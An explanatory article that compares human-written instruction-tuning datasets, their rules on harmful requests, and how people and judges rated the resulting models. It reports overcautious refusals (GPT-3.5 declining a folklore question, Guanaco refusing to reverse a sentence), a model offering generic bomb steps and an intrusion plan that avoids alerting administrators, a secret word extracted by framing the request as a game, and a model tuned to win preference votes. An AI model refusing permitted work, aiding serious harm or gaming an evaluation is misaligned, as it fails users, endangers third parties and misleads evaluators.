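Reviewers could catch such mistakes only in languages that had enough reviewers. In 12 languages, the five most active people contributed everything. A single volunteer did all the writing and editing in Zulu, and another did the same in Sindhi. Across the whole Aya dataset, raters approved of about 81% of the original pairs they saw, compared with 50% for xP3, an older collection built from templates. The raters belonged to the same project as the writers, so the gap may somewhat overstate Aya's advantage.

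Cohere For AI released the dataset under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, along with the code for its website, a set of test prompts and a collection of 513 million examples made by translating older datasets and fitting them into templates. Databricks also allows commercial use, but anyone who publishes an adapted version of its dataset must use a compatible license. People wrote No Robots too, but Hugging Face forbids commercial use of it, so a company looking to replace Alpaca's data could use the other three datasets but not this one.

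| Dataset | Writers | Size | Review | License |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, first release | Over 13,500 volunteers | 161,443 messages, 92,365 of them in complete trees | Three reviewers for each prompt and reply, plus rankings | Apache 2.0 |
| databricks-dolly-15k | Thousands of Databricks employees | About 15,000 pairs | No systematic review described; corrections after release | CC BY-SA 3.0 |
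| No Robots | "Skilled human annotators" | 10,000 examples | Not documented | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
| Aya Dataset | Volunteers, 2,997 registered | 204,114 pairs, 138,844 of them written from scratch | Editing and ratings by other volunteers | Apache 2.0 |

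## What were the writers told about harmful requests?

OpenAssistant gave its volunteers detailed rules about dangerous, illegal and hateful content. Databricks published its instructions for seven of its eight categories, and those instructions don't mention harm. The models were trained on the replies, not on either set of rules, so a rule could affect a model only by changing what people wrote or which messages the project kept.

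### Warning people instead of refusing

Kilcher and colleagues based their approach on informed consent, the principle that a doctor explains the risks of a treatment and the patient decides whether to have it. They wanted the assistant to warn people about dangerous activities and about the weaknesses of language models, such as made-up facts, rather than refuse whole categories of requests. It was supposed to refuse only requests for "illegal or highly inappropriate content".

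LAION's *Guidelines*, the rulebook on the project's website, required any advice on a high-risk topic "such as medicine, law or chemistry" to mention the potential dangers. The reply also had to tell the user that a language model can be wrong and that they should consult a professional before acting on its answer. But LAION told volunteers not to dodge a question unless it violated a guideline, so they were supposed to answer questions that merely made them uncomfortable.

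LAION's *Examples*, a companion page of model conversations, includes one that follows this approach closely. An Ethiopian user with a broken leg asks how to make a cast. The assistant urges them to see a doctor as soon as possible, mentions that Doctors Without Borders offers free care in Ethiopia, and offers to go on with the cast "despite the health risk", leaving the decision to the user.

The user gets less help in another example, where they want to set up fractal wood burning, a hobby that uses high-voltage electricity to burn branching patterns into wood. The assistant explains that a single slip could be fatal and recommends looking into a safer method first. It never says no, but it doesn't explain the setup, so this is a partial refusal.

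The examples did not always follow the rules. The reply about the cast warns that a home-made cast can't replace medical care, but omits the required warning that language models make mistakes. Another reply lists the European countries that offer assisted suicide, which is a legal and medical question, with no warning. The list was also out of date. It omitted Spain, which legalized euthanasia in 2021, and said Austria allowed only passive euthanasia, although Austria had allowed assisted suicide since 2022. Volunteers who learned from the examples would have picked up a looser standard than the rules set.

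### What volunteers could not write

LAION's short list of prohibitions covered text that violates the law of Germany, the UK, the US or the volunteer's own country. It also covered private information about third parties, and content encouraging violence, pedophilia or the violation of other people's rights.

A volunteer in Texas therefore had to respect German law, under which denying the Holocaust is a crime. But the legal rule covers only text that is itself illegal, and a text can help someone commit a crime without being illegal. It's unclear whether the rules cover shoplifting advice like the kind OpenAI's InstructGPT gave. Shoplifting violates the shop's rights, so the ban on encouraging such violations seems to apply, but a plain list of methods doesn't obviously encourage anyone. Most volunteers would probably have refused to write one anyway, partly out of common sense.

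The rule on self-harm depended on the user's intentions. Volunteers could not give information that someone might use for self-harm if there was "plausible suspicion of intent". LAION illustrated this with the question about assisted suicide. Asked on its own, it gets the list of countries. In a second conversation, the user first asks what to do about feeling worthless, and then asks the same question. This time the assistant gives no list. It says that it is worried and offers the number of a crisis line if the user names their country. (Volunteers could ask for a user's country, though not for anything that would identify them.)

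The last user message is the same in LAION's two conversations, so a model trained on such a pair would have to use the earlier messages to predict the right reply, which would be harder to learn than refusing every question about suicide.

Several other rules had an exception for user requests, so a volunteer could drop the friendly tone, offer opinions or present unverified information if asked. The bans on illegal text and on encouraging violence had no such exception. Two careful volunteers could have responded differently to a request for a fake news story. The accuracy rule allowed false information if the user asked for it, but LAION also told volunteers not to hide facts "to present a particular narrative", with no exception for requests.

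The rule to give at least two viewpoints on matters of opinion may have affected how the models handled politics. Kilcher and colleagues gave one of their models some of the political questionnaires that an earlier study had given ChatGPT, sampled several answers to each question and took the majority answer. They found its leanings "more balanced and varied" than ChatGPT's, but called the results very preliminary. The variety of people who wrote the replies may also explain the difference.

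### Few requests that called for a refusal

LAION told the volunteers who wrote the user's messages not to "jailbreak" the model, meaning to make requests that override its original purpose. It also told them not to write requests that "leave the assistant with no other choice but to refuse". They were therefore supposed to avoid the requests that volunteers playing the assistant had instructions to decline.

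LAION probably had good reasons for this. It was going to publish the conversations, and a volunteer who had come to answer questions about physics or cooking might not have stayed to read requests for violent material. But the data should contain plenty of warnings and few flat refusals. Some refusals must have got in anyway, because borderline questions like the one about assisted suicide were allowed and some of the many volunteers will have ignored the rules.

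Even a volunteer who followed the instructions had little guidance on how to word a flat refusal. LAION's example conversations under "inappropriate prompts" deal with gibberish and an insult. None of its examples shows the assistant declining to help with a crime.

Refusals are also hard to count. Kilcher and colleagues list several labels for the released messages, including hate speech, sexual content, violence and rudeness, but none for a reply that declines a request. Searching for stock phrases such as "sorry" or "I can't" would give misleading results. Among LAION's own examples, it would count the reply about the cast as a refusal, because that reply begins "I'm sorry to hear that" before offering to help. It would miss the replies that withhold the wood-burning instructions and the list of countries, which contain neither phrase.

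Refusals tend to be short, which reduces their share of the training loss, however many there are. Suppose one reply in 100 declined a request in 50 tokens and the other replies averaged 200 tokens. Refusals would then account for about 0.25% of the tokens in the loss. A model could still learn something from that share, since InstructGPT learned to follow requests in French from very little French data.

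LAION's rules required volunteers to tell users, on high-risk topics, that "as a language model" the assistant could be wrong. Some of these warnings may have been deleted, because the team searched for and removed messages containing phrases such as "as a large language model" to catch text pasted from ChatGPT. A volunteer who added the word "large" to the warning risked having the message deleted.

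### How reviewers applied the rules

Reviewers rated messages on a scale from "violent" to "harmless". LAION defined the scale narrowly, by whether a message describes explicit violence, or glorifies, encourages or downplays it. A polite guide to tax fraud would count as harmless, while an accurate account of a massacre might not. Using these ratings to select safe training data would therefore favor less violent messages, which could still be harmful in other ways.

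Reviewers could also tag hate speech, sexual content and private personal information, and moderators then looked at the tagged messages. The prohibitions for writers were narrower. The only sexual content they mentioned was pedophilia, and they mentioned hate speech only if it was illegal. A volunteer could therefore obey every listed prohibition and still have a message reviewed by a moderator.

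For a user's message, the tag "Not Appropriate" meant that there was no clear request, so by definition it didn't cover a clear request for help with a burglary. Reviewers could still give such a message a low quality rating, because quality meant following the guidelines, and they might have tagged it anyway if they went by the tag's name alone.

Reviewers could also mistake a good refusal for a bad reply, because LAION asked them whether a reply "fails to engage the request of the user", which a flat refusal arguably does. For both ratings and rankings, factual accuracy and helpfulness came "first and foremost". Rankers were supposed to penalize replies without adequate warnings, but also replies that buried the answer under superfluous details. If one reply about a medicine was complete but had no warning, and another had the warning but only half the answer, rankers had to decide for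 themselves which was worse.

The rankings affected only some models. They were the basis for the reward model, and Kilcher and colleagues trained one version of Falcon-40B only on the top-ranked threads. When a developer tunes a model on all the threads, a reply that lacks a required warning counts as much as one that has it.

### Dolly's instructions described tasks

In its published instructions, Databricks didn't tell employees to warn anyone, decline anything or avoid any subject. The instructions covered what kind of request to write and how much work it should take. A creative writing prompt should contain very specific constraints, "the more of them the better". An open question should need only general knowledge or a single search. A summary should take no more than three to five minutes.

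Dolly's data probably contain few refusals too. An employee who wrote both the prompt and the response would have had to make up a harmful request and then refuse it, and one who answered colleagues' questions could skip any awkward ones. Employees also had little reason to ask about crime in a contest run by their employer.

Without a rule, employees relied on their own judgment. One wrote a question about whether lilies are safe for cats and answered that they are toxic and don't belong in a house with cats, though nobody had told them to include such a warning. Employees handled matters of taste differently. Databricks had asked for opinions as well as facts in the open questions, and one employee called *Dexter* the best television series in the world because it is so exciting. Another, asked to choose between PlayStation and Xbox, replied that it depends on the gamer, much as OpenAssistant's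 rules would have required.

Databricks warned in its documentation for Dolly 2.0 that the model might reproduce objectionable material from its base model's training text, "potentially overtly" if someone explicitly asked for it. Tech Brew contrasted this warning with the guardrails on OpenAI's models.

Dolly's lack of rules about harm is another reason to prefer it as a test of generic tuning. If an OpenAssistant model warns a user about a dangerous hobby, it may have learned the warnings that LAION required. No published rule would explain the same warning from Dolly, so it must come from the employees' own habits, the base model's training text, or ChatGPT replies that employees pasted in despite the ban.

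The other two collections, No Robots and Aya, provide little information about this. The No Robots dataset card does not describe Hugging Face's instructions to the writers. Singh and colleagues acknowledged that Aya's website had no flag for toxic or harmful text, and they relied on other volunteers to catch such text.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic told paid workers

The InstructGPT contractors put helpfulness first when producing the training data, but for the final evaluations OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Harm now included bad real-world advice and the promotion of illegal activity. They could still prefer a much more helpful reply if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, but not in high-stakes areas such as medical or legal advice.

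OpenAI later published its *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), a first draft of rules for researchers and data labelers, drawn partly from documents the company had already used for RLHF. A later version, the *Model Spec* (2025), lists harmful instructions as a separate risk because an assistant "might cause harm by simply following user or developer instructions", a concern that the early InstructGPT training data did not reflect.

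Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, deliberately collected thousands of harmful requests for the "helpful and harmless" data it described in 2022. In one task, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two replies. In the other, they tried to get the model to write something harmful and chose the more harmful reply. Anthropic gave the workers few rules and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. OpenAssistant, by contrast, had many rules but discouraged the requests that would have tested them.

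Anthropic's method also has a gap, because nobody wrote a good refusal for the model to imitate. The workers chose between replies that a model had written, and in the second task they only marked the worse of the two.

### One request under each set of rules

The request for help with fractal wood burning shows how much the instructions differ. The OpenAssistant result below is a published model answer, and the others are results the instructions would probably have produced.

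| Instructions | What they required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Warn about the danger and don't dodge the question | A warning and a safer method, but no set-up steps |
| Dolly | Answer from general knowledge or a single search | Steps, a warning or both, depending on the employee |
| InstructGPT, training data | Put helpfulness first | Steps, perhaps with a caution |
| InstructGPT, final evaluation | Put truthfulness and harmlessness first | A higher rating for a reply that stresses the danger |
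| Anthropic, helpful task | Choose the more helpful reply | Either reply, depending on whether the worker finds steps or a warning more helpful |
| Anthropic, harmful task | Provoke harm and choose the more harmful reply | The reply with the steps, marked as the one to avoid |

Now suppose the user wants to use the equipment to injure a neighbor. OpenAssistant's rules clearly forbade helping, but they also told volunteers not to write such a request. A Databricks employee would have had no reason to write one. An Anthropic crowdworker might well have, because the task was to provoke harmful replies.

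## How did people rate the models trained on human-written data?

In April 2023, the OpenAssistant team asked people to compare GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, with a 12-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model trained partly on volunteers' writing. In the first version of their paper, Kilcher and colleagues reported that OpenAssistant won 48.3% of the comparisons in which voters chose a winner. But this figure depended heavily on six prompts that GPT-3.5 had declined to answer or had answered evasively.

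### A near-tie with ChatGPT

The study used 22 prompts, with one reply from each model. Voters could pick either reply or call a tie. The team recruited them through its Discord server and social media. It received 348 submissions with 7,042 comparisons, an average of about 20 per submission.

People who followed the project probably wished it well, and some may have written its training data. They could also sometimes tell which model was which. For example, when a prompt asked the assistant to act as a regular human and introduce itself, one reply began "Hello, I am Open Assistant!" and the other "Hello, my name is ChatGPT."

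The OpenAssistant model in the study was not trained only on human writing. The team tuned Pythia-12B on the volunteers' conversations and on Alpaca's data, whose replies came from an older OpenAI model. One released model that fits this description, OpenAssistant's *SFT-4 12B Model*, was built with even more distilled data. Its model card lists both datasets and gives an already tuned version of Pythia as the starting point. For that earlier tuning, OpenAssistant used Alpaca and several other collections, including GPT4All, whose replies came from GPT-3.5-turbo. Kilcher and colleagues don't say exactly which version they tested. If it was this one, its training data included replies from GPT-3.5-turbo, the model it was compared against.

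### Six prompts that GPT-3.5 did not fully answer

Kilcher and colleagues printed both models' replies to all 22 prompts, along with a table of votes per prompt. GPT-3.5 declined or hedged on six of them. These prompts concerned making a bomb, rating painkillers, a street fight, a ritual for summoning spirits, "ethical hacking" to get other people's credit card numbers, and the request to be a regular human. They are also the six that OpenAssistant won by a wide margin:

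| Prompts | Number | OpenAssistant's share of votes, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 declined or hedged | 6 | 81.7% |
| GPT-3.5 answered | 14 | 33.7% |
| All prompts, as published | 22 | 48.3% |

When both models answered, voters preferred GPT-3.5 about two to one.

The table of votes leaves out two prompts, one that begins "As a king" and one about the origin of the word "meme". Its rows therefore add up to 658 fewer comparisons than its totals, which is about what two prompts would have received. (The totals come to 7,064 comparisons, slightly more than the 7,042 in the text.) GPT-3.5 answered both missing prompts, so they belong with the fourteen. Adding them would raise OpenAssistant's share in that group to about 37% at most.

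The overall figure therefore depends as much on the choice of prompts as on the models. Weighting the two groups in the table by their number of prompts gives an average of 48.1%, almost exactly the published result. With only two prompts of the first kind among twenty, the same rates would have given OpenAssistant 38.5%. With ten, it would have scored 57.7% and appeared to beat ChatGPT. More voters would not have changed this, because they would all have judged the same 22 pairs of replies.

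The printed replies suggest why GPT-3.5 did better on the other prompts. Asked where the word "barn" comes from, GPT-3.5 correctly traced it to an Old English compound meaning "barley house", while OpenAssistant made up a Germanic root meaning "wooden structure". Asked for a program that gets data from the user and draws a bar graph, GPT-3.5 wrote one that does so. OpenAssistant's program has a comment that reads "Ask the user to enter some data", but it then uses two fixed lists of numbers instead of asking. Asked why spaceships in science fiction need huge rockets, OpenAssistant said that a ship's weight slows it down over time, which is wrong in empty space.

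Its replies were still fluent and friendly, and often longer than GPT-3.5's. A voter who didn't know the etymology of "barn" and didn't look it up would have had little reason to mark down the made-up answer.

### Voters preferred an answer to a refusal

On the bomb prompt, OpenAssistant's reply consisted of warnings followed by generic steps, while GPT-3.5 refused. Voters preferred OpenAssistant's reply by 219 to 86.

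This is 72% of the decided votes, less than OpenAssistant's share across the six prompts, so some voters probably cared about the danger. Others may have found the steps too vague to help anyone, or enjoyed seeing an assistant answer a question ChatGPT would not. Still, a large majority chose a reply that should not come from an assistant meant to cooperate with users but refuse to help with serious harm. Under OpenAssistant's own guidelines, volunteers were not supposed to encourage violence.

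Some of GPT-3.5's refusals were worse than OpenAssistant's answers. GPT-3.5 would not describe a ritual for summoning spirits, citing "safety and ethical considerations". OpenAssistant mentioned offerings, chanting and candles, which is a reasonable answer to a question about folklore. OpenAssistant also made a better attempt at playing a regular human. It introduced itself as a chatbot but then described its classes and friends, while GPT-3.5 only explained that it had no daily life.

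In the hacking prompt, the user wanted to take credit card and social security numbers from customers of companies such as Google. OpenAssistant gave a five-step plan for breaking into a company's network, mixed with reminders to act legally. The plan included testing the attack without alerting the administrators. GPT-3.5 said this was illegal and declined.

OpenAssistant gained votes by answering questions that GPT-3.5 had refused, whether the question was dangerous or was harmless and refused for no good reason. A developer who judged models by this win rate alone would conclude that all refusals are defects and remove them.

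The problem isn't limited to this group of voters. Someone comparing two replies sees what each offers the person who asked, while the people whose card numbers might be stolen have no vote. Instructions can correct for this to some extent, as when OpenAI told its contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation of InstructGPT. Without such instructions, a preference vote mostly measures helpfulness, which is only half of cooperative behavior, and even there it can miss errors that a reader doesn't notice.

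### Chatbot Arena

A larger test soon followed, with voters from outside the project. In late April 2023 LMSYS, the group that had built Vicuna, opened Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put any question they like to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. LMSYS turned the votes into Elo ratings, the system chess players use. The difference between two ratings gives the expected chance that model A beats model B:

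$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a model rated 100 points higher than its opponent has a 64% chance. After each vote the winner takes points from the loser, and an unexpected win moves more points than an expected one.

LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported ratings from the site's first week, when it had only open models, and OpenAssistant's Pythia-12B came third. A week later, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) added GPT-3.5-turbo and other proprietary models, with ratings based on 13,000 votes. By June, the ratings in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) were based on 42,000 votes.

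| Model | First week | 8 May | 19 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | | 1155 | 1130 |
| OpenAssistant (Pythia-12B) | 1065 | 928 | 924 |
| Alpaca-13B | 1008 | 904 | 930 |
| Dolly 2.0 (12B) | 944 | 863 | 850 |
| LLaMA-13B, not tuned | 932 | 826 | 826 |

OpenAssistant's rating fell by 137 points in a week, although the model had not become worse. The open models lost points because they lost many matches to newly added models. Only the differences between ratings in the same column are meaningful.

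The June ratings imply that OpenAssistant would beat GPT-3.5 about 23% of the time, less than half the rate in the project's own study and below the 33.7% from the prompts that GPT-3.5 answered. The sympathies of the study's voters may explain part of the gap, and Arena visitors may have asked harder questions. A change of model is a less likely explanation, because *leaderboard table 20230619* (2023), a copy of the Arena's results, links its OpenAssistant entry to the released model that fits the study's description. The Arena result is therefore not a test of purely human-written data either.

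Dolly 2.0 is closer to one, and it did badly. Its expected win rate was 17% against GPT-3.5 and only 53% against the untuned LLaMA-13B. Dolly may still have learned something from the employees' records, because its base model, Pythia, was much weaker than LLaMA. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, LMSYS's table gives LLaMA-13B a score of 47.0, while Dolly scored 25.7 and OpenAssistant's Pythia model 27.0, hardly better than guessing among four options.

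Comparing OpenAssistant with Dolly is fairer because both started from Pythia-12B. Based on the June ratings, OpenAssistant had a 60% chance of beating Dolly. The volunteers' conversations may explain that advantage, but so may the distilled data in OpenAssistant's training.

LMSYS also tested the models on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to 80 two-part questions and the maximum score is 10. The Pythia version of OpenAssistant scored 4.32 and Dolly 3.28. A larger OpenAssistant model based on LLaMA-30B scored 6.41, against 7.94 for GPT-3.5. The choice of base model apparently mattered a great deal, regardless of who wrote the training examples.

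All these ratings are approximate. Under the Elo method of early 2023, a model's rating depended partly on the order in which the votes arrived. In December, LMSYS switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates every model's strength from all the votes, and reported in *New models & Elo system update* that the ratings were significantly more stable.

Later rankings had a different weakness, because companies had learned to compete for votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticized the Arena over private testing and selective reporting. In April 2025, the Arena's operators complained that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 "customized" to "optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). This hardly affects the 2023 results for OpenAssistant and Dolly, but it shows that a preference score can become a poor guide to a model's other qualities once developers optimize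 for it.

### Benchmarks in the later version of the paper

The later version of the OpenAssistant paper drops the preference study and reports results on four benchmarks. The first is the average score on the seven multiple-choice tests that Databricks had also used for Dolly. The second is an Elo rating based on a language model's comparisons of the replies. The third, OpenAI Evals, is a varied collection of tasks, and the fourth, HumanEval, checks whether a model's programs work.

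| Model | Seven tests | Elo, judged by a model | OpenAI Evals | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (ChatGPT) | | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Pythia-12B, tuned | 60.28 | 997 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Falcon-40B, top-ranked threads only | 74.04 | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Falcon-40B, mixed data | 74.40 | 1053 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| LLaMA-30B, tuned | 68.03 | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA-30B, with RLHF | 68.51 | 1068 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

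Kilcher and colleagues write that their models "consistently" outperform the base models on the seven tests. The gains are small, and Pythia's score fell from 60.33 to 60.28. Falcon-40B rose from 72.29 to 74.04 or 74.40. The LLaMA comparison uses the untuned 65-billion-parameter model, which scored 67.24, less than the tuned models half its size.

The Falcon model tuned only on top-ranked threads is the most interesting, because its instruction data came from the OpenAssistant volunteers alone. The judge rated it 82 points above ChatGPT, which implies an expected win rate of 62%. But it solved only 9% of the programming problems, compared with 72% for ChatGPT, and scored 0.26 on OpenAI Evals, compared with 0.87. Its high rating evidently reflected its style, but it was much worse than ChatGPT at tasks whose results can be checked.

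Mixing in other datasets improved the model's score on OpenAI Evals and slightly improved its programming score, but lowered its rating from the judge by 139 points. RLHF raised LLaMA's Elo rating by 89 points but lowered its programming score from 0.20 to 0.15.

Kilcher and colleagues suggest that the ranks may conflict because automatic evaluation is unsuitable for language models or because different data leads to different abilities. They add that users found the OpenAssistant models "less robotic and more human-sounding" than commercial ones. That evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the high rating of the model tuned on the volunteers' best threads.

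### Guanaco

The best-known models trained on OpenAssistant's data, called Guanaco, came from another group, at the University of Washington. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team tuned LLaMA models of up to 65 billion parameters in 24 hours on a single graphics processor. For each large table of weights in the base model, they compressed the original weights to four bits each, kept them fixed, and trained two much smaller tables whose product adds a correction.

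The Guanaco team trained on only the top-ranked reply at every level of each conversation tree, about 9,000 examples in total, and used no reinforcement learning. They noted that Guanaco was the only top model in their comparison trained without proprietary data, since OpenAssistant's guidelines forbade text from ChatGPT. Some volunteers may have broken that rule, but the team added no distilled datasets, whereas OpenAssistant had added some when training its own Pythia model.

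The largest Guanaco's headline score was 99.3% of ChatGPT's. GPT-4 graded both models' answers out of ten on the 80 questions LMSYS had used for Vicuna. It tended to give a higher score to whichever answer it was shown first, so Dettmers and colleagues averaged the results from both orders, which were 96.7% and 101.9%. The margin of error was 4.4 percentage points.

They also paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare the models' answers to these questions in pairs, and had GPT-4 make the same comparisons. For a further test, GPT-4 judged answers to 953 user messages that came from OpenAssistant's data but were not used for training. MMLU scores for the four Guanaco sizes show how their knowledge differed:

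| Model | MMLU | Elo, human raters | Elo, GPT-4, 80 questions | Elo, GPT-4, 953 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco 7B | 36.6 | 1010 | 879 | 860 |
| Guanaco 13B | 46.4 | 975 | 913 | 885 |
| Guanaco 33B | 57.0 | 1009 | 992 | 1002 |
| Guanaco 65B | 62.2 | 1023 | 1022 | 1008 |
| ChatGPT | | 916 | 966 | 1015 |

Human raters preferred every size of Guanaco to ChatGPT. Their ratings imply that the largest would beat ChatGPT 65% of the time and the smallest 63%. The smallest model had far less knowledge than the largest, but people rated the two only 13 rating points apart and put the 13-billion-parameter model below both. GPT-4, by contrast, gave steadily higher ratings to larger models.

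One explanation is that all four models had learned the same style from the same conversations, and the raters responded mostly to style. Chance probably played a part too, since there were only 80 questions. The raters often disagreed with each other, with an agreement score of 0.42, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between GPT-4 and the majority of raters was lower, at 0.25. When Dettmers and colleagues compared answers from ChatGPT and the largest Guanaco themselves, they too disagreed in many cases about which was better.

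ChatGPT did slightly better than Guanaco on the 953 OpenAssistant messages, even though Guanaco had trained on conversations from the same source. ChatGPT was also ahead in the Arena, where the 33-billion-parameter Guanaco's June rating of 1065 implied a 41% win rate against GPT-3.5. That is well short of parity, but impressive for a model tuned on 9,000 examples from volunteers. Dettmers and colleagues themselves concluded that chatbot benchmarks were "not trustworthy" measures of chatbot quality.

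"QLoRA: Efficient Finetuning of Quantized LLMs" includes little safety testing. In its one check, on social bias, the largest Guanaco averaged 43.5, compared with 66.6 for the LLaMA base model, where a lower score means the model is less likely to produce biased text. The paper leaves other kinds of bias for later work.

Researchers also looked for Guanaco's failures by hand. The model rejected the claim that scientists had confirmed the Earth is flat, and said it couldn't know the time. But it refused to reverse the words in a harmless sentence and offered to explain the sentence's grammar instead. It was also told to keep the word "banana" secret. It refused to reveal the word when asked directly, but revealed it when the user called the request a game.

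When asked to factorize 1833, Guanaco incorrectly labeled the number prime and then gave a wrong factorization. Dettmers and colleagues pointed out both errors, but their own answer, 3 × 17 × 43, was also wrong because it equals 2,193. The correct factorization is 3 × 13 × 47. A rater who didn't do the multiplication would have missed their mistake too.

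## Do human-written examples train better or worse assistants than ChatGPT's replies?

In 2023, Wang and colleagues tuned the same LLaMA base model on twelve datasets, one at a time, with the same chat format and training settings. When GPT-4 judged the answers, the model trained on OpenAssistant's conversations came fairly close to the best ones trained on replies from ChatGPT or GPT-4, while the model trained on Dolly's records did far worse. This comparison removed most of the differences in size, base model and training method that prevent the ratings of Dolly, Guanaco and OpenAssistant's own models from showing which data is better.

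### One base model and twelve datasets

The judging used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 requests. For each request, GPT-4 compared the tuned model's answer with one from text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model that generated Alpaca's data, and picked the better. These are the results for 13-billion-parameter models tuned on five of the datasets. GPT4-Alpaca consists of Alpaca's requests with new replies from GPT-4.

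| Dataset | Writer of the replies | Examples | Average reply, in tokens | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Databricks employees | 15,011 | 91.3 | 13.7% |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 52,002 | 64.6 | 21.9% |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 34,795 | 212.5 | 58.1% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 52,002 | 161.8 | 63.1% |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT and other chatbots | 168,864 | 357.8 | 70.5% |

Whether people or a model wrote the replies is a poor predictor of how good the resulting assistant will be. People wrote both Dolly and OpenAssistant, but the assistants trained on them scored 44.4 percentage points apart. The gap between two distilled datasets, Alpaca and ShareGPT, was 48.6 points. OpenAssistant was only 12.4 points behind ShareGPT and 5 points behind GPT4-Alpaca. The five datasets ranked in the same order when Wang and colleagues used the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA.

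The comparison is still not perfectly even. The team didn't cut these datasets to the same size, so the ShareGPT model was trained on eleven times as many examples as the Dolly model. OpenAssistant may have had a small advantage because 188 of the 805 test requests came from that project. Alpaca was at a disadvantage because it was trained to imitate text-davinci-003, the model it was compared against, and even a perfect copy would win only about half the time. GPT-4 may also rate answers that resemble its own higher, which would help GPT4-Alpaca.

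### Benchmarks gave a different order

Wang and colleagues also tested the models on tasks with checkable answers. MMLU is the 57-subject exam on which Dolly 2.0 had done little better than guessing. GSM consists of grade-school math problems, BBH of difficult reasoning tasks, and TyDiQA of questions in many languages, each with a passage that contains the answer. The HumanEval score is the estimated chance that at least one of ten programs the model writes works.

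| Test | Before tuning | Dolly | OpenAssistant | Alpaca | GPT4-Alpaca | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.3 | 45.6 | 43.3 | 45.0 | 46.9 | 49.3 |
| GSM | 14.5 | 18.0 | 15.0 | 9.5 | 16.5 | 27.0 |
| BBH | 39.3 | 28.4 | 39.6 | 36.6 | 38.8 | 40.4 |
| TyDiQA | 43.2 | 46.5 | 33.4 | 31.1 | 23.5 | 30.5 |
| HumanEval | 28.6 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 29.9 | 36.6 | 34.1 |
| Average of the five | 33.6 | 33.9 | 32.6 | 30.4 | 32.5 | 36.3 |

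ShareGPT is first again, but Dolly moves from last place to second because of TyDiQA, the one test where Dolly's records raised the score and the other four datasets lowered it. Without TyDiQA, Dolly falls to fourth, just ahead of Alpaca.

Dolly might do well on that test partly because its closed questions have the same format. The scoring may also help, because it compares the words in an answer with those in a reference answer, so a chatty reply can lose points even if it is correct. Wang and colleagues blame the losses of other datasets on their style and their lack of examples in other languages.

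Only ShareGPT raised the average more than about three points above the untuned model's. Some differences between datasets are also tiny. Dolly's lead over OpenAssistant on GSM amounts to six problems, because the team used only 200. On AlpacaEval, OpenAssistant led Dolly by more than 44 points. The volunteers' conversations mostly taught the model to answer open requests in a way that scored well with GPT-4 as the judge.

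### Longer answers won

GPT-4 favored long answers. ShareGPT's replies average 358 tokens, OpenAssistant's 212 and Dolly's 91, and the models trained on them rank in the same order by win rate. Wang and colleagues then counted the unique tokens in the tuned models' answers, counting each repeated token once. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, this count had a correlation of 0.96 with win rate, where 1 would be a perfect straight line.

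Wang and colleagues then tried a "dummy evaluator" that ignored content and always chose the answer with more unique tokens. The win rates it produced were generally higher than GPT-4's but closely correlated with them, and a linear fit explained 91% of the variation. The researchers didn't believe GPT-4 was merely counting tokens, since it did well on so many other tasks. Longer answers often contain more information, so the correlation doesn't show whether GPT-4 favored answers for their length or their information.

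The length of the training replies is a less reliable guide to win rate. Dolly's replies are longer on average than Alpaca's, and OpenAssistant's are longer than GPT4-Alpaca's, but in both cases the dataset with longer replies has the lower win rate. Dolly's average may be misleading, because its longest replies run to thousands of words and a few of those can raise the average well above the length of a typical reply.

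The people who ran these projects influenced how long the examples were, OpenAssistant through a progress bar and Databricks through a preference for quick tasks. Some of the 44-point gap between OpenAssistant and Dolly may therefore come from those choices rather than the quality of the writing.

### The "human mix"

Wang and colleagues also trained models on what they called a human data mixture, which won only 35.0% of its AlpacaEval comparisons at the 13-billion-parameter size. This looks like evidence against human writing, but most of the mixture is not conversation that people wrote from scratch:

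| Part of the mixture | Examples | Average reply, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN V2 | 100,000 | 31.2 |
| Chain-of-thought data | 100,000 | 53.2 |
| OpenAssistant | 34,795 | 212.5 |
| Dolly | 15,011 | 91.3 |

FLAN V2 is a collection of older academic datasets, for tasks such as text classification, that researchers had turned into instructions. The chain-of-thought data are similar but include the reasoning steps behind each answer. Together they make up 80% of the examples, but OpenAssistant's replies are so much longer that they supply roughly half of the reply tokens. The volunteers' writing therefore still had a large influence on the loss.

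The model trained on FLAN alone won 3.2% of comparisons, and the one trained on the chain-of-thought data won 6.0%. Adding both datasets to OpenAssistant's conversations sharply lowered the win rate, though it raised the score on the math problems from 15.0 to 38.5. Even a 65-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture won only 43.4%, compared with 51.4% for a model a tenth of the size trained on OpenAssistant's data alone.

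The mixture matters because the study's human raters judged answers from a model trained on it, but none from models trained on OpenAssistant or Dolly alone. Wang and colleagues recruited 18 raters, all researchers at the Allen Institute for AI or students at the University of Washington. The raters read answers to 332 requests without knowing which model had written them. They marked whether each answer was acceptable, then chose the more helpful of two answers, and could use Google to check facts.

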